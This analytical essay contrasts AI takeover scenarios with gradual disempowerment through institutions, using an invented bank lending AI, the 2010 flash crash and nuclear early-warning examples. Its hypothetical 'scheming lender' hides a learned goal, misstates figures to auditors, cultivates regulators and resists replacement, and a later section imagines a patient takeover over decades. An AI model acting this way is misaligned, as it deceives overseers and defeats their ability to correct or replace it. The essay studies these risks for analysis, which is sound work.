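# AI risk from institutions and AI risk from rogue superintelligence: what the distinction gains and what it loses

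## What is being compared

Researchers who think that artificial intelligence (AI) could do lasting damage to humanity give two different accounts of how. In a takeover argument, the danger is that AI systems with goals of their own could seize control from people. In a societal-function argument, the danger comes from the roles that AI takes over within institutions such as firms, states and media, and it can exist even if every system does exactly what its owner asks. Critics often call takeover arguments science fiction, which can mean more than one thing.

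### One bank, told twice

Suppose a country's largest bank hands its lending to an AI system. The system reads applications, sets interest rates and decides which builders get the credit they need to survive a bad winter. After a few years it makes most of the country's loans.

Suppose the system has goals of its own. Its developers trained it to raise the long-run value of the loan book, but it learned a slightly different goal, which is to keep as much capital as possible flowing through its own decisions. Nobody notices, because for years both goals lead to the same decisions. But the goal it learned gives it a reason to avoid being replaced. It lends at low rates to the data centres it runs on and to firms whose owners sit on the regulator's board, and it subtly misstates the figures it sends to the auditors. When the bank finally tries to replace it, the records are unreliable and half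 the people who would have to approve the change owe money on loans the system made.

Suppose instead that the system works as ordered. It pursues the bank's aim, it reports its results accurately, and defaults fall, so the bank stops replacing loan officers who retire. The regulator can't read a million files a day, so it buys a similar system to check the bank's. Fifteen years later, no one at the bank has ever judged a loan. When a town scores badly and gets no credit, the mayor complains, but the person who answers the phone lacks the authority to change the score and doesn't know enough to say whether it is fair. The off switch still works, but nobody presses it because that would cut off credit across the country.

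In both cases the country ends up with lending decisions that people cannot correct, but the remedies differ. Better training might have prevented the problem at the bank with the scheming lender. It would not help the bank with the obedient lender, which needs loan officers, a right of appeal and perhaps a law that reserves some lending decisions for people.

Neither story needs a human villain, so both differ from misuse of the same bank's model, where the police would have criminals to look for. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) imagines a bank that uses a model to review business loans, and fraudsters who discover a string of characters that makes the model approve them. A few hundred or a thousand people could then collect thousands of loans worth a few million dollars each.

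### The terms

The lending system is an AI agent, software that carries out long tasks without a person supervising every step. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* explains that an agent may browse the internet, run code, deal with other systems and make decisions over long periods, so mistakes can pile up before anyone steps in. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) says an agent "goes rogue" when it takes action beyond the task someone asked it to perform. Under this definition, the scheming lender goes rogue the first time it distorts a figure, even slightly, but the obedient lender never does, however badly things turn out for the town.

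A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower and less precise standard, usually something like matching people across a broad range of intellectual work. Most takeover arguments assume at least AGI. The obedient lender could be much less capable, since it only has to be cheap and roughly adequate. Carlini expects firms to have strong economic reasons to replace employees with AI even where the employees would do the job better.

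Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what people want. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* describes it by its signs: models that act without human authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. A system could be misaligned for years without showing any of these signs. The scheming lender, for example, shows none while its aim happens to coincide with the bank's. Some authors also call institutions misaligned. In that sense, a bank that prospers while its town's economy fails is misaligned, whether or not it uses software.

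Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. The bank with the obedient lender has very little control, even though the switch works, because pressing it would do more damage than anyone could accept.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) takes a definition of this kind from the philosopher Toby Ord, and notes that another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, includes all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Ord adds that such a catastrophe must be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves out harms that build up until a society collapses, and it does seem unwise for a definition to specify how fast the disaster must be. No lending system would cause an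 existential catastrophe on its own, whether it schemed or obeyed. Most of the difficulty for both arguments is in showing how harm from one bank's system could become a catastrophe for all of humanity.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average claim costs $500,000, the risk in the last sense is $5,000 per consultation. Two people can agree on every fact about the bank and still disagree about whether it is "a risk", because one means a cause and the other means a probability.

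The two stories about the bank are scenarios, which are descriptions of future events that people use to explore, illustrate or forecast. A mechanism is a causal process that can be stated without a particular story about the future. The mechanism behind the obedient lender is that when machines do a job more cheaply, people stop learning the job and then cannot check the machines. The mechanism behind the scheming lender is that almost any lasting aim is easier for a system to achieve if nobody replaces the system. A framing is a choice of which causes, actors and remedies to put at the centre of a problem. The headlines "Algorithm deceives auditors" and "Bank lets last loan officer go" could be two framings of events at the same bank in the same week.

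A societal function is work that keeps an institution going, such as farming, manufacturing, collecting taxes, settling disputes in court or reporting the news. As long as people do this work, the institution depends on them, and they can refuse. Carlini's example is surveillance. In 1900, a government that wanted to follow a dissident needed a team of trained people on the street. Any of them might have thought the work was wrong and objected, told a newspaper or quit. A language model, he writes, "will never refuse to do the work". Using a model for surveillance therefore makes it cheaper and also removes the people who could have refused. Societal-function arguments are based on this second effect, which in its general form is called gradual disempowerment.

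### From Butler to Good

Both stories about the bank appear in an earlier form in one Victorian letter. In June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, which the novelist Samuel Butler had signed "Cellarius". Butler predicted that machines would succeed humanity in "the supremacy of the earth" without an uprising. They would gain power because people find them useful and give up more and more of their working lives to tending them. The machines would treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to build, feed and mend them. Butler wanted every machine destroyed at once, and added that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. It is hard to know how far he was joking, since he also looked forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines", but the letter already contains the idea of machines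 that nobody can switch off.

In 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing made a blunter prediction, referring back to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how machines could cause harm. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he complained that people had "pooh-poohed" Butler because they assumed that nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put in. As counterexamples, he cited checkers programs that learned from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. He thought bad results should be expected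 when people have told a machine its purpose incompletely and the machine acts too fast for them to learn what is going wrong and step in.

Wiener illustrated this with fairy tales. In "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. The wish is granted literally, and a bottle factory programmed for maximum output would follow its instructions in the same way. Its owner might go bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also feared a machine that learned war from war games and won "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of the country. His argument does not depend on the tales. ABC News, looking back in 2026, credits him with warning that machines would pursue their own objectives. I think the main danger in his paper is slightly different and closer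 to the bottle factory, namely that machines would pursue the objectives people gave them.

The mathematician Irving J. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously.

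Later takeover theorists were less comfortable with being associated with science fiction. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described its interest as rational analysis of AI risks, "not storytelling". It dismissed as science fiction the "robot rebellion", in which AIs come to resent their low status. It warned instead that an AI could be indifferent to humans and might have other uses for the scarce resources they need to survive.

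### The 2023 statement and the replies

On 30 May 2023 several hundred people signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

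The sentence contains no mechanism, and its drafters kept it short on purpose. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that brevity would unite experts who might disagree on specifics. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble about the difficulty of voicing concern over the most severe risks. People with differing views did sign. Within days of signing, the security technologist Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI was about as serious as pandemics and nuclear war, and worth attention without panic. In the press release, Hendrycks listed "disempowerment" among the immediate risks, next to misinformation and malicious use. The signatures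 therefore show that many prominent people were worried about AI, but they are poor evidence for a takeover argument.

Several replies compared the disaster scenarios to science fiction. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, considered such scenarios unrealistic, according to a BBC report carried by TVC News. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and worked at Meta, wrote that the most common reaction among AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom is face palming". IBTimes UK's *AI pioneers claim AI could bring about the extinction of humanity* also reports the remark. Hinton had rejected the comparison earlier that month, telling the Washington Post, "This is not science fiction," according to Fortune (2023). He thought then that superintelligence might be only 20 years off.

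The exchange recurred in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development and researchers who had left the company warned of extinction. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking". ABC News sorted doomsday scenarios into two categories, a self-improving superintelligence that controls people and a rogue state or criminal who uses AI as a weapon, but the obedient lender fits neither.

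### What "science fiction" can mean

Someone who calls a claim science fiction may mean that its author made it up, that it resembles a story everyone knows, or that it is unlikely to come true. Only the last is an objection to the claim's truth.

The lending system is made up, as was Wiener's bottle factory. An invented case can show how a process would run, and anyone who rejects that account has to find the step that fails. But it is a mistake to offer the case as evidence that such things happen, or of how often they do.

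The most common form of the complaint is that the extinction scenario resembles science fiction. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) traces the scenario to the *Terminator* films. In *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Nathan Sanders concede that such fears sound like science fiction but insist that the people who hold them are serious. Neither observation settles whether the scenario could happen, since film-makers were not trying to depict only impossible events. The resemblance may still help to explain why people believe in the scenario. If Guerrero-Saade is right that the stories attract a certain kind of recruit to the AI companies, then the number of believers there is weaker evidence for the scenario, though this doesn't weaken the argument they believe.

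The same essay reports a cleverer version from Ted Chiang, himself a science-fiction writer. Chiang thinks that fear of AI is really fear of uncontrolled capitalism, and that the paperclip maximiser (an imagined AI that consumes the Earth's resources to make paperclips) is a caricature of a start-up's business plan. This may be right about why people are afraid, but it is an odd rebuttal. If firms already pursue narrow goals in ways that harm everyone else, it is easier to believe that a machine could too.

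Arguing that extinction is improbable takes more work. Matt Duckham, one of the experts quoted in RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, made a start in 2023 by calling it absurd to compare AI with war and pandemics, because the technology consists of "just statistical models". Others have disputed that. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, objects in the Los Angeles Times column that extinction forecasts are closer to "prophecies", because each rests on critical assumptions that nobody can test. Strictly, that is a reason to be less confident in the forecasts, and it applies equally to a confident forecast that all will be well or that banks will lose the skill of lending.

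Vermeer and his colleagues also examined three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule extinction out, but they found that each route required human action and that anyone who attempted it would face large obstacles. Gulf News reports that they concluded AI could not at present cause a nuclear launch, because of the safeguards in command and control. They added that this could change if governments built AI models into the decision chain.

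## Four differences that are often treated as one

The two stories about the bank differ in where the trouble comes from, but both take years, neither needs a superintelligence, and both are invented. Most public comparisons change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

Six weeks after the extinction statement, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023), in *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, made a comparison of this kind. He dismissed the paperclip maximiser as science fiction and offered a different worry, which is that people hand everyday judgements to algorithms, such as whom to hire or who should get a loan, and gradually lose the ability to make them. The danger he rejects comes from a machine's goals, ends in a cataclysm, needs far more capable AI than existed in 2023 and reaches the reader as a tale about paperclips. The danger he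 accepts comes from people's habits, grows gradually, needs only ordinary software and reaches the reader as a mechanism. (He also expects humanity to survive it, so it is not an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.)

That contrast combines four separate questions. Does the harm come from an AI's goals, or from incentives among people and organisations? How fast does it arrive? How capable must the AI be? Does the author argue by telling a story or by stating a mechanism?

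An answer to one of them may not help answer the others. In the essay, which Scientific American reprinted, Eisikovits argued that AI was far from able to plan the steps needed to shut down traffic lights so that its user could get a restaurant table. That is a claim about capability, and agents that carry out long tasks have since weakened it. But those agents don't show that such a system would try to shut down the traffic lights, and they have no bearing on whether loan officers lose their judgement.

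### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019 most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Their example was the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped start a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology can contribute to a disaster without malfunctioning or being misused.

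Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this a structural perspective. Their test for when to use it is whether the risk would fall much if one malicious person had better motives or one engineer took more care. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause is structural. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The test separates the two banks, because better training could fix only the scheming lender.

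Real cases don't always fit these distinctions neatly. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had disabled it. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. A more cautious engineer might have saved the victim's life, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressure.

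The word "structural" also unhelpfully suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, as Rohin Shah points out in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. By contrast, he notes, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is about what would lower the risk, not who is to blame. Someone can hold Uber's engineers responsible and still doubt that replacing them would have made the cars much safer.

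The 2019 categories don't suit takeover arguments well. If an accident is any case of an AI system behaving in unintended ways, the category includes both a system that deceives its auditors and a car that misreads the road. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classes harm as misalignment when the AI knows that its developer did not intend the action, and as a mistake when the AI does not realise that it is causing harm. It keeps misuse separate because defences against hostile people differ from defences against hostile AI. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of many agents where no single one is at fault. Its proposed strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because structural risks often each need a separate approach. That division is sensible for engineers, but it leaves very different dangers under the structural label, which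 could cover both a slow loss of lending skill and a nuclear crisis.

Even when researchers name the same risk, they do not always agree on what causes it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from the literature, records whether each source attributes a risk to humans or to AI, and whether it presents the harm as intentional. Sources consistently describe misuse as something humans do on purpose, and they generally describe unfair discrimination as an unintentional result of AI systems. They are not consistent about many other risks, perhaps because authors disagree or because the risks themselves are more complicated.

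### How capable the AI must be

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes three ways of picturing advanced AI. In the superintelligence perspective, it is an agent vastly more able than any human. In the ecology perspective, it is a great variety of systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. In the general-purpose-technology perspective, it is a technology like steam power or electricity, so even mundane systems could lower the cost of surveillance, reduce the share of income that goes to workers or undermine nuclear stability.

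Dafoe says that the superintelligence perspective identifies a sufficient condition for existential risk but not a necessary one. He also considers it most illuminating if AI improves very fast, which makes speed and capability harder to distinguish. His own examples still distinguish them. Under the ecology perspective he places Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which imagines capable machine agents that displace humans through economic competition, without any single event in which a superintelligence takes over.

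To illustrate structural risk, Dafoe lists some consequences of the combustion engine: urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to fault any one person or group for them. They also happen at very different speeds, since a blitzkrieg can defeat a country in weeks and a suburb takes decades to spread.

Dafoe considers the three perspectives compatible, but the weight people give each one affects where they put their effort. People who think a superintelligence will arrive soon have reason to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, while those who expect trouble from AI as a general-purpose technology also need economists, historians and experts on nuclear command. He adds that addressing an indirect cause can be more effective, much as policies to reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy.

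### Two meanings of "fast"

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides the subject more finely, along seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether anyone means to cause the harm.
- **Competency:** whether the harm comes from an AI succeeding at something or failing at it.
- **Entity:** whether humans, AI or both are the source.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent causes the harm or many do through their interactions.
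- **Linearity:** whether the causal path is direct or runs through feedback and cascades.
- **Reach:** whether the harm falls on those involved or on outsiders.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a knock-on effect.

Chin applies these seven dimensions to six risks, including "sudden loss of control" and "gradual loss of control". Both names refer to speed, which is not one of the dimensions. In Chin's analysis, the two risks differ mainly in that a single AI directly causes the sudden one, while the gradual one arises from many agents and tangled feedback. Chin says that the list of dimensions is not exhaustive. Still, the names imply that a single AI acts quickly and that many systems together act slowly, though the analysis requires neither.

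Chin's historical precedent for sudden loss of control is the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the military overthrew an elected government after 46 years of democratic rule. Chin uses the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, as the precedent for gradual loss of control because the move to automated high-frequency trading had taken years, even though the market collapsed in minutes.

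That is a fair reason, and it means that "how fast?" can refer to either the time a dangerous situation takes to build up or the time the harm then takes to arrive. For example, a government might have twenty years to fix a fragile market but only five minutes to stop a crash. The same ambiguity explains why CeSIA's textbook chapter *Systemic Risks* says that systemic risks "emerge gradually" even though its examples include "flash wars" and trading systems that cause turmoil faster than people can respond. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk also combines a long build-up with a final collapse.

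### The flash crash

The crash involved very simple software. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, by the economists Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces the regulators' account, in which the company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule has an obvious weakness, because a price fall that makes everyone else trade more also makes the program sell more.

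In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts. By then the standing orders to buy had dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover. Elsewhere, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% different from those a few minutes earlier. Within about 25 minutes of the pause, the E-mini had nearly returned to its starting price.

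Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. They examined every account that traded the contract on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders on the day of the crash, and these made about 29% of that day's trades by volume. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000, and they had no obligation to buy more.

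This case seems at least partly structural, because the actions of one seller or one manipulator may explain the crash that afternoon but not why markets remained prone to such events. Without the mutual fund's order, the market would probably not have crashed when it did. The case also involves alleged misuse, since in 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulation that included placing E-mini orders that he planned to cancel, shortly before the crash. But Kirilenko and colleagues point to similar events in the market for US government debt in October 2014 and suggest that they may be part of a "new normal".

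The crash therefore shows that ordinary institutions can cause sudden harm even when their machines have almost no intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that such harm can be catastrophic, since prices recovered the same afternoon.

### A lender with thirty years

The scheming lender could also take control slowly, without any dramatic act. Over thirty years, with branches in a dozen countries, it could offer slightly better terms to politicians who oppose audits and wait for difficult regulators to retire. Eventually, governments could not finance a budget without it. People would have refused this arrangement if they had understood it, so the lender would have taken control against their will.

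Some definitions of takeover cover such a case. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?*, which introduces two posts by Sam Clarke and a co-author, defines an AI takeover as a scenario in which AI systems whose goals are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. The definition has no deadline. Chin's categories have no obvious place for the patient lender. The lender differs from gradual loss of control because it is a single agent with a hidden aim, and it is neither superintelligent nor sudden.

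Patience can partly replace capability. A system that has to win within a week must get past every safeguard at once, while the lending system can wait for each to weaken. But thirty years also gives people many chances to notice what is happening, and the bank may retrain or replace the system long before it succeeds. A system that expected to be replaced would have a reason to hurry. These problems would probably make a slow takeover difficult, but they don't make the idea incoherent.

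### Nuclear warning between rivals

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI could weaken deterrence by processing data well enough for one state to track its rival's submarines and missiles. A state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. A resulting war might involve no AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

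Suppose both states respond by automating their warning systems, because each believes the other could strike before a committee could meet. In a crisis, one side disperses its missiles as a precaution. The other side's system correctly reports unusual activity, so its generals raise their alert level, and the first side's system correctly reports that too. Each president now has a few minutes to decide. Both would prefer an hour, but neither will accept a slower system unless the other does too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work on the same problem with autonomous weapons. He expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did and left it at a disadvantage "because they're operating at machine speed".

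Here the build-up takes years, the harm could arrive within an hour, and the cause is rivalry between states. The AI only has to classify signals. A false alarm might still set off the war accidentally, but officers with an hour to check it would probably have caught it. The safeguards that Vermeer and his colleagues found in nuclear command would have to weaken first, and a government might weaken them partly because it fears a faster rival. The cities would also take far longer to recover than share prices did in 2010, which rebounded the same afternoon.

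### Stories, mechanisms and the usual pairings

Takeover arguments are often abstract, although people who contrast science fiction with sober analysis tend to assume that they are stories and that arguments about institutions are not. Chin complains that proponents of the case for sudden takeover typically argue from a few assumptions that catastrophe is the default outcome once someone builds a superintelligence, without spelling out the physical steps. Chin had to borrow a work of fiction to draw a flowchart of those steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out the concern as an argument with six premises, which a reader can dispute one at a time.

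CeSIA explains the danger from institutions with a story, the "production web" from Critch and Russell's taxonomy of AI risks. Automated companies outcompete those that keep people in the loop, and the resulting economy uses up resources that humans need to survive. CeSIA notes that the story doesn't require AI agents, but thinks they would make it more plausible. Writers can explain either danger with a story or a mechanism, so it is unfair to compare the stories told about one with the mechanisms proposed for the other.

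| Case | Where the cause lies | How fast the harm arrives | AI capability needed | Form of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient lender | Incentives at the bank and regulator | Over years | Modest | Story, with a mechanism behind it |
| Flash crash | Interaction of traders | In minutes, after years of build-up | Very low | Historical record |
| Automated nuclear warning | Rivalry between states | Within hours, after years of build-up | Modest | Mechanism, with an invented crisis |
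| Patient lender | The AI's goal | Over decades | Planning and concealment | Story, with a mechanism behind it |
| Sudden takeover | The AI's goals | Quickly, perhaps without warning | Superintelligence | Premises, sometimes a story |

No answer in the table logically requires another, and one coherent counterexample is enough to show this, even if it is improbable. The patient lender has goals of its own but is slow and falls short of superintelligence. The flash crash was institutional and abrupt. A superintelligence that obeyed every order could still displace people over decades, because firms and governments would have little reason to employ them.

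Some pairings are nevertheless common, for reasons that could turn out to be wrong. Writers who warn of an AI takeover often link an AI's goals to speed and great capability because an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would produce both. If AI systems improve themselves only slowly, the sudden takeover becomes less likely, but the patient lender remains possible. Writers concerned with institutions usually assume gradual harm from modest systems because organisations take years to retrain staff and rewrite rules. More capable AI could shorten that delay, so a bank that would have spent fifteen years replacing its loan officers might do it in two.

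## How people could lose influence without any AI rebelling

The bank with the obedient lender leaves one town short of credit. For the same process to become an existential catastrophe, it would have to spread through the economy, government and culture, and people would have to be unable to reverse it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that both could happen. They first circulated the argument in January 2025 and published a shorter version at a leading machine-learning conference later that year. It consists of six claims:

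1. Large social systems such as economies and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, it weakens both kinds of influence, so the systems may drift away from what people want.
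4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Drift in one system can make drift in the others worse, because money shapes politics and culture, and both of these shape the economy.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events. If they also cannot reverse it, that is an existential catastrophe.

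Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI were as obedient as the lender. Their argument depends on people losing influence once institutions stop needing them. It could hold even if AI followed bad incentives no more readily than people do.

### Institutions that need people

People have explicit control over institutions when they can reject what they dislike. Customers can buy bread from another bakery, and voters can replace a government. People also have implicit control, which works without anyone asking for it, because institutions need their work and support. A bakery has to pay its bakers enough that they turn up, and a government that wants taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

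Suppose a country's national income is 100 and the state takes 25% of all income, whoever earns it. At first, wages make up 60 of the 100, and the owners of capital (machines, land and firms) receive the other 40. Then AI takes over so much work that wages fall to 20. In the last row of the table, AI also makes the country four times as rich.

| | Wages | Capital income | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Total tax |
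|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| After AI, no growth | 20 | 80 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| After AI, income of 400 | 80 | 320 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Without growth, the government's total revenue stays at 25, but the part that comes from workers falls from 15 to 5. Before AI, a general strike would threaten that 15 and much of the 10 from capital, since factories earn little when nobody comes to work. Afterwards, a strike would threaten only the 5, because the machines would keep running.

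A separate paper, *Position* (2026), proposes a tax on the tokens (small units of text) that AI models process. It concludes that states in this situation would lose their incentive to look after citizens, and compares them to states that live on oil revenue. The arithmetic alone doesn't establish this, because the table shows where the money comes from but not who decides how to spend it.

An institution's need for people may not be what makes it treat them well. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers and treated them appallingly. Labour gives people influence mainly when they can refuse to work, and it isn't their only source of influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies spend heavily on them, partly because pensioners vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. The link between labour and good treatment therefore seems to be a tendency, with exceptions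 in both directions. Nobody has seen a state that needs almost no human labour, so nobody knows how much influence people would have from the other sources alone.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In the last row of the table, workers earn 80, a third more than before AI, but they supply only a fifth of the state's revenue, down from three-fifths. This is relative disempowerment, in which people have a smaller share of influence but may live better than ever. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need. The middle row is closer to this, since wages have fallen by two-thirds and the economy has not grown to make up for it.

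People may become worse off in absolute terms even if the economy grows. If AI companies can outbid households for land and electricity, workers with a third more money may still have smaller and colder homes than before. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction, because people need substantial resources to flourish and would have no way to claim them.

This is the most doubtful step in the argument. A country that had become four times as rich could feed and house everyone for a small part of its income, and it isn't obvious why the people in charge would refuse. If people are still in charge, they have families and neighbours, and many would probably want to be generous. But everyone else would then depend on that generosity, and would have lost the means to insist if it ran out. A relative loss might do little harm for decades but still make an absolute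 loss easier later.

### How one loss could cause another

Institutions already profit from some things that harm people, and AI may be better at finding those profits. A bank may discover that it earns most from customers who run out of money a few days before payday and pay a fee each time. A loan officer who knew these customers might be ashamed to encourage this, but an obedient AI lender would do so if the bank's targets rewarded it, and it could find every such customer in the country in an afternoon.

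Changes in the economy could then weaken people's influence over politics and culture. Suppose firms that automate grow richer than firms that don't, and spend some of the money on lobbying for laws that favour automation and some on media that AI increasingly produces. Voters who might have objected hear little about the laws, so the laws pass and the firms automate further, which could all happen without anyone planning it.

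But the same connections can protect people. People now own the wealth, cast all the votes and make most of the culture, and each of these helps to preserve the others. Voters can tax firms, for example, and the taxes can pay for schools and public broadcasters. Something other than the dependence between economy, state and culture must therefore start the decline. In this argument it is competition, because a firm that replaces expensive people with cheap machines can undersell one that doesn't, whatever the owners of either would prefer.

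Competition could have this effect even before AI can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, points out that workers will probably first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Members of such a team might rely on the assistant so heavily that the work no longer reflects their own values. If these teams still outcompeted people who worked unaided, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values even though a person approved all of it. This is a conjecture about markets, and conversations with chatbots alone can't confirm it.

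*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a government might lose the ability to govern. AI systems that select information for officials favour whatever attracts attention, so money goes to visible crises while slower problems get worse. Each crisis uses up emergency funds and takes analysts away from long-term work, and some of them leave. Officials begin to see human deliberation as a harmful delay, so they delegate more to the AI systems. Once too little expertise remains, officials have little reason to rebuild it, because that would take money from the current crisis and from the AI systems dealing with it. The systems go on applying values that people gave them decades earlier, and nobody knows enough to challenge the results.

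In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity fell below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With safeguards, such as procedures for contesting decisions, it took 25 to 35 years. These figures come from Sahoo's own equations, with no data from any real government, so they are not much use as a forecast. The main processes in the model also all strengthen one another, so it is unsurprising that the safeguards delayed the outcome without preventing it.

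The loss of expertise is easier to believe than the dates. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations that replace workers with AI often save money by using up skills they will later need to keep complex systems running, which it calls "capability debt". Its clearest example is software, where people still need to check and maintain AI-generated code. A company that stops hiring junior programmers saves money immediately but may have trouble finding senior ones in ten years.

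### Shares, votes and advisers

An obvious reply to the tax example is that workers can own capital. If workers own half the capital in the table, they receive 80 of the 100 before AI (60 in wages and 20 in capital income). Afterwards, without growth, they receive 60 (20 in wages and 40 in capital income). Their income falls by a quarter, which is much less alarming than a fall of two-thirds, and they still pay 15 of the state's 25 in tax.

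Owning shares does not give people the same kind of power as working, though. Bakers can stop the supply of bread by refusing to work, a power that the bakery's shareholders lack. Shareholders receive profits because courts and police enforce their claim, so people who live on dividends depend heavily on the state, at a time when the state depends less on them. Property has always needed courts, but someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, and in the economy that the table describes there might be very little work available. Many people also own no shares.

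*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, proposes a new kind of company through which AI agents could act. It considers the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment, and replies that many of the protections against this would be political, since people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

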